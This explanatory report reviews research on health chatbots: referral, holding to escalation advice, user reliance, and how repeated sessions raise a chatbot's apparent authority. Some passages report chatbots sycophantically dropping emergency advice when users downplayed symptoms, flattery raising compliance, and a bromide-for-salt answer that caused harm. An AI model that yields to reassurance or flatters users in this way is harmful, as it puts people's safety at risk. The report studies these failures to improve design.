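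A chatbot can also remove a step by making the referral itself. Limbic Access sits on the websites of NHS talking therapies services, asks patients for the information the service needs and sends it in. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) studied 129,400 patients. Fourteen of the 28 services in the comparison used the chatbot, according to a summary by C4TBH, a research centre. According to The Loh Down on Science's *Bot Therapy*, referrals at services with the chatbot rose 15%, more than twice the rise elsewhere, and referrals among people from ethnic minorities rose 29%.

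The study was not randomised, so services that adopted the chatbot may have been growing for other reasons, and the lead researchers worked for Limbic. The patients had also already reached a therapy service's website, whereas the bookkeeper hasn't decided that she needs a doctor. Still, each extra referral was a form that reached a clinic, which is firmer evidence than a click or someone's memory of making a phone call.

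None of these studies concerned physical symptoms, so they don't show how many people with a worrying headache would ring a GP. But they give more support for making the next step easy than for writing a more persuasive message. For example, a general chatbot could show a button that dials the surgery, or draft the online request for the user to send.

### Holding firm when the user objects

People often respond to an escalation prompt with a reason not to follow it. OpenAI's HealthBench, a widely used test of medical chatbots, doesn't capture what happens next, because it ends with the chatbot's reply, before the user can object. For each conversation, physicians wrote a list of criteria that add or subtract points, and a model checks which ones the reply meets. The score is the points earned as a share of the points available. In an invented emergency, a reply might earn 10 points for telling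 the user to call an ambulance and 5 for putting that first, and lose 8 for suggesting a wait. A reply that gave the instruction only in its last paragraph, and didn't suggest waiting, would score 10 out of 15, or 67%. Emergency referral is one of seven themes, and it includes cases that aren't emergencies, so a reply can also lose points for needless alarm. But the overall score combines all seven themes, so it doesn't measure emergency referral separately.

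*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested the objections using three health chatbots on WhatsApp: a diabetes and lifestyle coach for women in Kenya, a hearing-health assistant in South Africa and a screening tool for a breathing programme in India. A language model played the users, with personas based on real conversations, for up to ten exchanges per conversation. Each chatbot ran on two different underlying models.

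The chatbots usually recognised an emergency at first but backed down when the user played down the symptoms. A simulated woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less. The Kenyan chatbot told her to get help, but when she replied that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot, it agreed that this "can be normal". In a South African scenario, a child with an ear infection had developed a bad headache and was avoiding light, which can mean meningitis. When the parent wrote that the light now seemed to bother him less, the chatbot called it "wonderful news". At the start, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its advice in only 2 of 9 scenarios of this kind.

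This looks worse than the result of the ChatGPT Health test, where a relative's reassuring remark, included in the original message, had little effect in clear emergencies. In SIM-UT, the user was objecting to advice the chatbot had already given, so the chatbot had to retract that advice to agree with her.

After several rounds of revision, the Kenyan chatbot kept its advice to seek care in every such scenario on both models. One woman, 18 weeks pregnant and bleeding, gave six reasons in a row for not going to the hospital: it was a tiny amount, it had almost stopped, she didn't want to waste the hospital's time, she had no pain, her partner was at work, and the internet said spotting was common. Each time, the chatbot responded to her reason and repeated that she should go now. When she mentioned her partner, it suggested a neighbour, a relative or a taxi.

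The South African result was less satisfactory. The revised chatbot refused seven times to say that the child could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything stronger than "clinic or pharmacy soon". It had stopped giving false reassurance, but it still didn't tell the parent the right type of care to seek or a deadline for seeking it.

Some of the Kenyan chatbot's failures came from the software around the model, so giving the model new instructions was not enough to fix them. One component closed the conversation whenever the user wrote a message such as "thanks" or "sawa" (Swahili for "okay"), even if an emergency was unresolved. Another was supposed to hand worrying cases to a clinician but sent the user back to the main menu. After this happened to one simulated mother, she disclosed voices telling her to harm her baby, but her message went to the menu and no human received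 it. The developers changed the software so that it records the concern, alerts the clinical team, queues the conversation for a human and keeps the concern open when the chatbot resumes.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. In the first three of the four Kenyan rounds, a fault meant that details from each test conversation carried over into the next, so the early scores are unreliable. The same model played the users and marked the conversations, and in Kenya and South Africa a single clinician set the correct level of urgency. The chatbot was right to keep to its advice in all of these scenarios, so they can't show whether it would change its advice when it should.

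### What may lower the urgency

Allowing only new clinical facts to lower the urgency would prevent most of these failures. A long drive, a busy partner or a wish for reassurance can change how the user gets to care or which service the chatbot suggests, but not how soon she needs care.

Some of the objections in SIM-UT do contain clinical facts. Bleeding that has stopped is different from bleeding that hasn't, and a child who minds the light less may be improving, so Mittal and colleagues are not quite right to classify these remarks as minimisation without new clinical information. A better test is whether the chatbot would have given the less urgent advice if it had known the fact from the start. Bleeding at 18 weeks would have needed a prompt examination even if the patient had first described it as light and finished, so the advice should not change.

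The same test lets the chatbot change its advice when a user makes a real correction. Suppose a man writes that his headache "came on all at once", and the chatbot tells him to call an ambulance. He replies that he only meant he remembers the moment it started, and that it built up over the evening. The red flag is a headache that reaches full force within five minutes, and his took longer. If he had said so in his first message, the chatbot would not have mentioned an ambulance, so it should withdraw the advice, explain why, and ask about other red flags. The same rule should apply when the chatbot makes a mistake, such as overlooking the "no" in "no stiff neck".

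A man who dreads hospitals could invent the same correction, and the chatbot has no way to check. It can at least avoid suggesting the answer by asking "How long did it take to reach its worst?" rather than "So it wasn't sudden?", which invites a yes. The reply should also keep the safety-netting advice about what to do if the pain does strike suddenly later.

An escalation prompt is hardest to get right when a clinician has already reassured the user. In the 32-week scenario, the revised chatbot kept advising the user to seek care even after she said her midwife had advised otherwise. That was right if the midwife had only made a general remark about sleepy babies. But if the midwife had examined her that afternoon, knowing that the baby had moved less all day, a clinician had already made the judgement the chatbot was referring her for. The chatbot should ask what the midwife knew and whether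 she checked the baby. If the user isn't sure, a second call to the maternity unit is a small inconvenience compared with the possible harm.

### When to repeat a prompt

Being firm requires repeating the prompt, but people learn to ignore messages they see too often, which is known as warning fatigue. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) adapted the Koko message for repeated use in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*. Over two weeks, 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts answered several short surveys a day on their phones. Anyone who rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10 received the message, at most once a day. It went out 221 times to 36 people, who opened and answered it 87% of the time. In the surveys an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service.

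The researchers suggest that the messages may have lost their effect because they never changed. Their data offer little support for this explanation, because people responded in much the same way the first time. Of the 13 who were asked during their first encounter how likely they were to use a service, none answered "very likely". Many participants had expected from the start that helplines would be useless, and those who had called one before rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. The study also had no control group, and an hour is a short time to act. It is better evidence that repeating advice doesn't help when people have already rejected it than that repetition made good advice less effective.

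ResourceBot sent the same slides each time, while the Kenyan chatbot held firm while responding to what the woman had just written. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly, but responding to what the user writes gives them a reason to keep reading. The Spring Health guide similarly marks down chatbots that repeat safety questions when nothing suggests the risk has risen.

A repeated prompt is worth the user's attention when a new fact makes the case more urgent, when she raises an objection the chatbot can answer, or when she mentions the symptom again without having acted. Users learn to skip a prompt that appears under every reply, even those unrelated to health, or that uses the same words for a mild headache and a sudden one. If a message appears unpredictably, as ChatGPT Health's crisis banner does, users can't tell whether its absence means anything.

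The software needs a record of which concerns are still open, like the one the Kenyan developers added. Suppose the bookkeeper has been told to see her GP and then asks for help with a spreadsheet. The chatbot doesn't have to mention the headache again unless it suspects an emergency. If she asks about painkillers, it should answer and add one line: "You still need to see your GP this week about the coughing. Were you able to get through?" If she couldn't, it can suggest 111 instead of telling her to see her GP again. Once she has an appointment for Thursday, it should stop telling her to book one and help her list the dates of her headaches. It then needs to repeat only the safety-netting, because a sudden, violent headache on Wednesday night would still be an emergency.

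## How far people rely on chatbot medical advice

Reliance is the extent to which a person's decision follows the system's advice. The bookkeeper gains nothing from a clear instruction to see a GP this week if she ignores it, and a mistaken "these are tension headaches" does her little harm if she rings the surgery anyway. Over-reliance means giving the advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance means giving it less.

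To detect either one, researchers need to know what the person would have done alone, what the system advised, what the person then did, and which choice was right. Suppose the right choice for the bookkeeper is to see her GP.

| Her plan before the chat | The chatbot's advice | What she does | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | See a GP | Sees a GP | Useful reliance |
| Wait | See a GP | Waits | Under-reliance |
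| See a GP | Rest at home | Rests at home | Over-reliance |
| See a GP | Rest at home | Sees a GP | Useful resistance |

Researchers measure reliance by comparing rates over many decisions, because a single case can be hard to interpret. If a person already planned to do what the chatbot advised, researchers can't tell from her decision whether she relied on it. A single bad outcome doesn't prove over-reliance either, because someone who sensibly follows advice that is right 19 times in 20 will occasionally be misled.

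*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered 736 case questions both alone and with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. Physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and rejected the model's answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Accuracy rose overall because they corrected more errors than they introduced.

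### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people without medical training. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person up to two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined they were the patient at home, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

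The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the NHS website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

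| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while chatting with a participant | Chose the right disposition when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people who used them named one in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people who used the models. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

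Participants given a chatbot chose the right level of care in less than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate. Every group, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The two results have different causes. The models almost always identified a relevant condition, so nearly all of the loss in identifying conditions occurred in the conversation between the model and the person. But even with the full scenario, the models chose the right disposition (whether and where to seek care) only 56.3% of the time. A participant who passed on every fact and followed the model's choice would still have been wrong in over four cases in ten. For this decision, the models' own errors were therefore a bigger problem than the conversation.

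The trial also compared chatbot users with people who could use the internet and the NHS website. It shows that these chatbots were no better than the usual sources, but it doesn't show how much a chatbot would help, for example, someone who has no other reliable source in their own language.

Participants who used GPT-4o made no better decisions than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. A company that measures its health chatbot by user satisfaction could easily miss that the chatbot isn't improving users' decisions.

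### Facts that never reached the model

The models' results fell from about 95% alone to about 69% in conversation, which suggests that participants often left out something important. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the symptoms of gallstones didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

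In another pair of conversations, two people given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which explains part of the difference, though Bean and colleagues treat the pair as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. The first reply was still inadequate, because a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent assessment however it began, and a follow-up question could have established how it began.

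Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" The bookkeeper did the same by repeating her husband's remark about screens. Prompts like these can lead to a discussion of stress or screens without any questions about what else has changed. One participant deliberately withheld a fact to test whether the model's suggestions were right. This is a reasonable way to check a friend's guess, but it is risky with a chatbot that may not ask for the missing information.

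Doctors ask questions because they don't expect patients to know which facts matter. A later experiment suggests that chatbots also benefit from asking questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to discuss their real symptoms with one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four gathered more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses, some by asking standard medical questions and others by asking questions the model chose.

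All four were more accurate than the version that let the user lead, by an average of about 28%. The chatbot was counted as correct if its five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant later reported receiving from a clinician. The standard questions led to slightly higher accuracy than the model's own questions (77.5% against 72.1%), but the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy therefore seems to depend mainly on whether the chatbot asks questions at all.

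This evidence has limits for anyone deciding whether to see a doctor. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and diagnoses recalled from memory can be wrong. More importantly, Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, whereas Bean and colleagues measured what people concluded from the conversation. A better interview would have helped the participant with gallstones, but not the people who received the right answer and didn't use it.

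### Correct suggestions that people did not take up

In the British trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants included one in their final answer only about a third of the time. Participants therefore left out roughly half of the models' correct suggestions.

One reason is that the models gave wrong suggestions alongside the correct ones. They named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions at the end, of which 38.7% were right. They would have done almost as well by picking from the models' suggestions at random. Participants evidently couldn't tell which of two or three plausible explanations fitted the case, which was the judgement they had wanted help with.

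Long replies can also hide the recommended action, as the emergency replies in AcuityBench did. Hua and colleagues give the example of a reply to a dizzy user that mixes self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. The user's next step is to answer a question, but the question appears only at the end.

Some participants may also have had good reason to doubt the advice. In one conversation, a model recommended that a person in the UK call an incomplete American phone number and Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. In two others, the model started with a correct answer and then added incorrect ones as the participant gave more details. Someone who notices an obvious mistake about phone numbers may reasonably trust the accompanying medical advice less, even when some of it is correct.

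The trial can't show how much of this was under-reliance in the strict sense. Participants answered only after the chat, so nobody knows what they would have decided before it. Some may have rejected a correct suggestion, while others may never have noticed it.

### Whether newer chatbots close the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and chatbots have improved a great deal since. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the expected triage level in 77.3% of its responses to questions about breathing problems and advised too little urgency in 4.7%. The cases differ from those in the British trial, so the 77.3% can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 64.7%. But a better model would at least improve the best result a careful user could get.

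Users won't necessarily get closer to that ceiling. The 2024 models could already identify the relevant conditions almost perfectly, yet people using them did worse than people using a search engine. More medical knowledge would not have fixed that part of the problem. Newer chatbots might fix it if they ask better questions and write clearer recommendations, but this needs to be tested with people.

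Few such tests exist. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a completed randomised trial that compares people using a language model with people using ordinary internet search. The trial also recorded each person's first guess, so its results should distinguish useful reliance from harmful reliance.

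Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* (2026) reports on a small American study in which 98 real patients at a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment, while doctors watched live. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds they had set in advance, but they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six conversations. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. Every patient already had an appointment, so the results can't show whether the chatbot would have sent anyone to a doctor or kept anyone away.

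Bean and colleagues repeated their ten scenarios with another model playing the patient, a method developers might use to avoid the expense of human trials. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, far better than real people had done with the same chatbots. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right disposition in either all ten attempts or none. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult when choosing a disposition, and didn't predict which they would find difficult when naming conditions.

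This is a reason to be cautious about PatientAgentBench and Mittal and colleagues' WhatsApp tests, which both used simulated users. Those tests can still expose a fault, because a chatbot that backs down with a simulated mother could do the same with a real one. A good score is less informative, since real patients may leave out and misread more than simulated ones.

### Evidence that people accept advice readily

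Other studies seem to point the opposite way. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, an American site where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers for accuracy. The researchers then showed members of the public a mix of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and less accurate AI answers, without saying who had written them.

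| Rating by the public | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention, out of 5 | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

In a separate experiment, people who were asked whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer guessed correctly about half the time, no better than chance. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones.

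The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. The differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance, so the results show that people were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI answers as the doctors' answers. An answer counted as "low accuracy" even if one physician rated it accurate and the other three rated it "maybe". The doctors' answers were a modest standard because they were short forum posts, some of them hard to follow. Participants were imagining somebody else's problem, and GPT-3 is now several generations old.

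Poor answers that readers accept as valid are still a concern for a referral system. Shekar and colleagues found that readers judged the weaker answers valid in 87% of ratings, so most readers had no useful way to notice that physicians doubted them. A newer model would give fewer poor answers, but they would probably be at least as well written.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked people whether they had acted on a chatbot's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, and among those who had discussed health it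 was 73.0%.

In the control group, 59.5% of people also said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions, which were about a hobby. They may have been agreeable, or the suggestions may have been easy to follow. The difference of 16 percentage points is therefore better evidence of the effect of discussing a personal problem than the headline figure of 75%.

Luettgau and colleagues found little sign that people were more careful when the stakes were higher. Over 60% reported following the advice even when a model had classified it as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it. However, the researchers had screened every reply and replaced any that their software flagged as potentially harmful. Participants had few chances to follow bad advice, so the high rates don't show over-reliance,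 because most of the advice was good. The researchers also did not recruit people who were ill.

Self-reports may overstate how much people act on advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out their decision if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed what they did with the money. This shows that people can praise advice without acting on it. The result may not carry over to medicine, because a donation is a matter of values and a person with a swollen calf has more reason to follow advice.

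Another survey gives a lower figure for health advice. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), 30 of the 63 people who had used chatbots for health information had followed the advice. This rate was lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media, which the researchers interpret as caution. But cautious users would be expected to check more, and only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, also a lower rate than for the other sources. Both rates are imprecise because the number of chatbot users was small.

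### How people can ignore good advice and accept bad advice

These findings conflict only if each person has a fixed level of trust in chatbots, so that someone with too little trust rejects good and bad advice alike and someone with too much accepts both. The physicians in the reliance study rejected good advice and accepted bad advice at similar rates, which suggests that they had trouble telling the two apart.

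People who can't judge the medical content of an answer have to rely on other cues, such as how clearly it reads or whether it cites a reference. The physicians' results show how these cues can mislead. When the model's advice had no supporting citation, they accepted 34% of its useful corrections and resisted 92% of its errors. With a citation, they accepted 77% of the corrections but resisted only 35% of the errors. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, but the citations seem to have made the physicians more willing to accept the advice without making them better at judging it.

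Whether that extra willingness helps depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the doctor. Take 100 cases in which only one of them is right. If the model is right in 80, these rates imply that cited advice would correct 62 of the doctor's errors and cause 13 new ones, while advice without citations would correct 27 and cause two. Cited advice is clearly better in that case. If the model is right in only 30, cited advice would do more harm than good, correcting 23 errors and causing 46, while advice without citations would correct 10 and cause six.

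The public may be no better than physicians at making this distinction. Two participants in the British trial seem to have treated the model like a person, and one explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". In the AI Security Institute's trial, people were slightly more likely to report following advice when the model had their personal details (77.7% against 73.6%). A chatbot that mentions the bookkeeper's age and long working hours may sound better informed about her headache than it is. An exploratory analysis also found that people followed advice more when the model flattered them, though this doesn't show that flattery was the cause.

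However, people do consider the reasons they are given. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people in the same research rarely adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. This protection is probably weaker in medicine, because most adults can recognise a poor argument about a broken promise, but far fewer can recognise one about why a headache is harmless.

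The tasks also differed. Shekar and colleagues asked people to evaluate one finished answer, while Bean and colleagues had participants run the conversation themselves, sort through several suggestions and make a choice. A person could trust every reply in such a conversation and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Designers therefore can't fix both errors just by raising or lowering people's trust in a chatbot. In the risk-card experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust in chatbots but didn't become more confident about when to rely on them. A more promising approach is to give users a reason they can check, as the prompt about the bookkeeper's cough does, and a single recommended action.

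### What people report doing afterwards

Surveys cover real decisions, unlike the trials with invented scenarios. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 58% of Americans who had asked a chatbot about their physical health said they followed up with a doctor or other health professional, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Younger adults were less likely to follow up than older ones.

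Neither figure directly measures how often chatbots refer people to clinicians or replace them. Someone who asked about vitamins may have had no reason to see a doctor, and someone who asked about chest pain may already have had an appointment. The lower rate for mental health could mean that chatbots more often replace a therapist, or that therapists are harder to find and afford.

Raynes and Maese report that 14% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days told Gallup that its information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in that time. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) adds that 84% of the same group still saw a provider. Only 4% of these users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, so at least 10 of every 14 who skipped a visit did not strongly trust it.

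Both organisations project the 14% to about 14 million American adults, which would require about 100 million people to have used AI for health information in the past 30 days. But they report that only 25% of adults, or about 66 million people, have ever used it for this. Even if all of them had done so in the past 30 days, 14% would be only about 9 million people. Neither organisation explains the difference.

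Even an exact count of skipped visits wouldn't show how many people were harmed, because the survey has no information on what was wrong with the people who skipped them, how urgent it was or what happened to them. If one in 1,000 of 9 million skipped visits would have caught something serious in time, 9,000 people missed that chance, and at one in 100 the figure would be 90,000. If nearly all the visits were for colds, the main effect was to save time and money. In the same survey, 19% of recent users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures and 22% said it had helped them identify problems earlier, but they could be mistaken about both.

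Surveys are also likely to miss the most dangerous errors. Eleven per cent of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe, but those users had noticed the problem and could ignore the advice. Someone who believed a chatbot's mistaken assurance that a symptom was harmless would have nothing to report until the illness got worse, and if they became seriously ill, they might never answer the survey. To measure harm, researchers would have to link people's chatbot questions to their later medical records and compare their health with that of similar people who hadn't used a chatbot.

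*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, notes that people in laboratory studies said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. But most of this evidence also concerned what people intended to do, and researchers rarely observed whether participants sought care.

Case reports describe harm from relying on chatbot advice. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. For three months he ate sodium bromide instead of table salt. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre; the normal maximum is 7.3. He spent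 three weeks in hospital.

His case fits the definition of over-reliance, since he made a lasting change to his diet based on an answer no clinician had checked. He also played a part himself, as he had studied nutrition at college, had already decided that chloride was the problem and treated the change as an experiment on himself. A chatbot could have interrupted this by asking what he wanted the substitute for.

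One case can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people received similar advice and ignored it, or followed it without going to a hospital. It also can't show how current chatbots behave. When Illingworth asked four of them the man's question in October 2026, none repeated the mistake. He thought their remaining weakness was leaving things out, which a reader is even less likely to notice than a wrong answer.

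## Why repeated sessions make a chatbot seem more authoritative

Most studies of reliance cover a single conversation, but the bookkeeper has had four. By the time she mentions the cough, she has read three reassuring answers about her headaches. No clinician has examined her, and the second and third answers used almost no new information. Even so, the explanation may feel more settled to her than it did on the first evening.

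Apparent authority is the weight a user gives a chatbot's answers, which can exceed what the evidence behind them supports. Because it depends on the user's beliefs, it can grow even if the software and the medical facts stay the same. Accuracy is how often the answers are right, which can't be measured by asking users how much they trust the chatbot. That trust is justified when the answers turn out right and the user would have noticed if they had been wrong. In law, "apparent authority" has an unrelated meaning, an agent's power to bind a company whose conduct has led outsiders to believe the agent may act for it.

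Users can warm to a chatbot without giving its opinions more weight. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, a small experiment, people spent five days chatting with a friendly AI and also kept a journal for comparison. They rated AI as much more empathic after the chats than after the journaling (by 0.74 standard deviations), but trusted it about the same (a difference of 0.08 standard deviations).

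### Five days of advice from the same chatbot

Researchers at Google DeepMind measured how opinions of a chatbot change with repeated use. In their trial, *Tailored to you*, 992 people completed five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships, on topics such as setting boundaries and showing affection. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group's chatbot started afresh each day. The memory group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the survey group's chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire the person filled in beforehand.

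| Rating after each session | Average change per session, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19 |
| Competence | +0.15 |
| Usefulness | +0.12 |
| Willingness to act on that day's advice | +0.08 |
| Appropriateness of its behaviour | 0.00 |

Memory wasn't necessary for any of these increases. Ratings of competence and usefulness rose at about the same rate in all three groups, including the one whose chatbot remembered nothing. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the advice, and the survey group then caught up faster. Ratings of appropriateness stayed flat, which suggests that people weren't simply giving higher marks for everything as the week went on.

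The changes were small. Willingness to act on the advice rose by 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a point between the first day and the fifth. A shift that small would matter mainly to someone who was close to undecided about seeing a doctor.

Before and after the five days, the participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking various people for advice. The control and memory groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts. The survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady, and it ended 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than the control group did. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so is less likely to take a human adviser's place, but they did not test this explanation.

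The fall in comfort with experts is the most worrying result for a referral system, because people who feel less comfortable asking an expert may put off doing so. But the experts in the question were therapists and relationship counsellors, and the researchers did not record whether anyone avoided one. Every group also used a chatbot, so the fall might have come from spending five days examining their relationships, which could make people more reluctant to discuss them with others even without AI. The results also leave out the roughly 10% of participants who dropped out, who may have liked the chatbot less.

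The trial doesn't show whether repeated sessions lead people to accept bad advice, because it tested behaviour only once, after the fifth session. Participants listed uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI assistant, half of which were impossible, such as slicing bread. The personalised groups accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the control group. Without a test on the first day, we can't tell whether participants would have accepted fewer then.

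### Longer studies

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, followed 19 adults aged 18 to 33 who used an emotional support companion for 14 days, in 1,093 sessions. Participants' opening accounts shrank by 3.4% a day and their messages by 4.3% a day, so by the last day they were about 36% and 44% shorter. Meanwhile, their average rating of the companion's helpfulness rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

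Some of this came from participants' skill in using the system. One wrote short openings because they knew the companion would ask follow-up questions, and another couldn't tell whether the system had improved or "I interacted with it better". Less encouragingly, one person shared less after receiving repetitive advice, and for the participant who wrote short openings, nearly identical replies became more acceptable through "a basic kind of natural acceptance towards the AI".

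The study had no comparison group, and willingness to act on the guidance did not reliably rise. The companion also remembered earlier conversations, so it may have lost little information when messages got shorter. If people with symptoms behaved the same way with a chatbot that has no memory, they would give it fewer facts while valuing its answers more. For example, the bookkeeper might open her fourth conversation with "headache again" and leave out the cough.

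*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that found less growth over time. It followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks and assigned most of them to discuss personal dilemmas with an AI in 12 sessions. The AI kept no memory between sessions, and it agreed with participants, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on their group. Of the session ratings, only feeling understood increased over time; helpfulness, certainty and the intention to act on the advice did not.

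The DeepMind increases may therefore be an early effect that levels off after a few days, or they may depend on the model and the topics. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which the user was considering or had taken an unwise action, so people may have had more reason to doubt a chatbot. Either way, a five-day trend does not justify predicting that users will believe anything after months of use.

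The subject of the conversations also matters. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, participants chose whom they would want to talk to about personal issues, and could choose more than one option.

| Assigned conversations | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
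|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People in the non-personal group also used a chatbot every day, but their preferences hardly moved, so daily use alone was evidently not enough to make it seem a better confidant. By analogy, asking a chatbot about her headaches may raise the bookkeeper's confidence in its medical opinion more than asking it about spreadsheets. However, the researchers did not ask about health, and they measured stated preferences rather than whom people turned to.

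### The missing trial of symptom advice

No published study seems to have followed patients' trust in a chatbot's symptom advice from one session to the next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can users trust AI doctors?*, observe that too little research has examined how using AI doctors relates to judgements of their credibility. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) is the nearest long-term study, though it concerns exercise. It reports that people's views of a coaching chatbot improved modestly over six weeks, but 18 participants did not finish, and those who stayed may have been the ones who found it useful.

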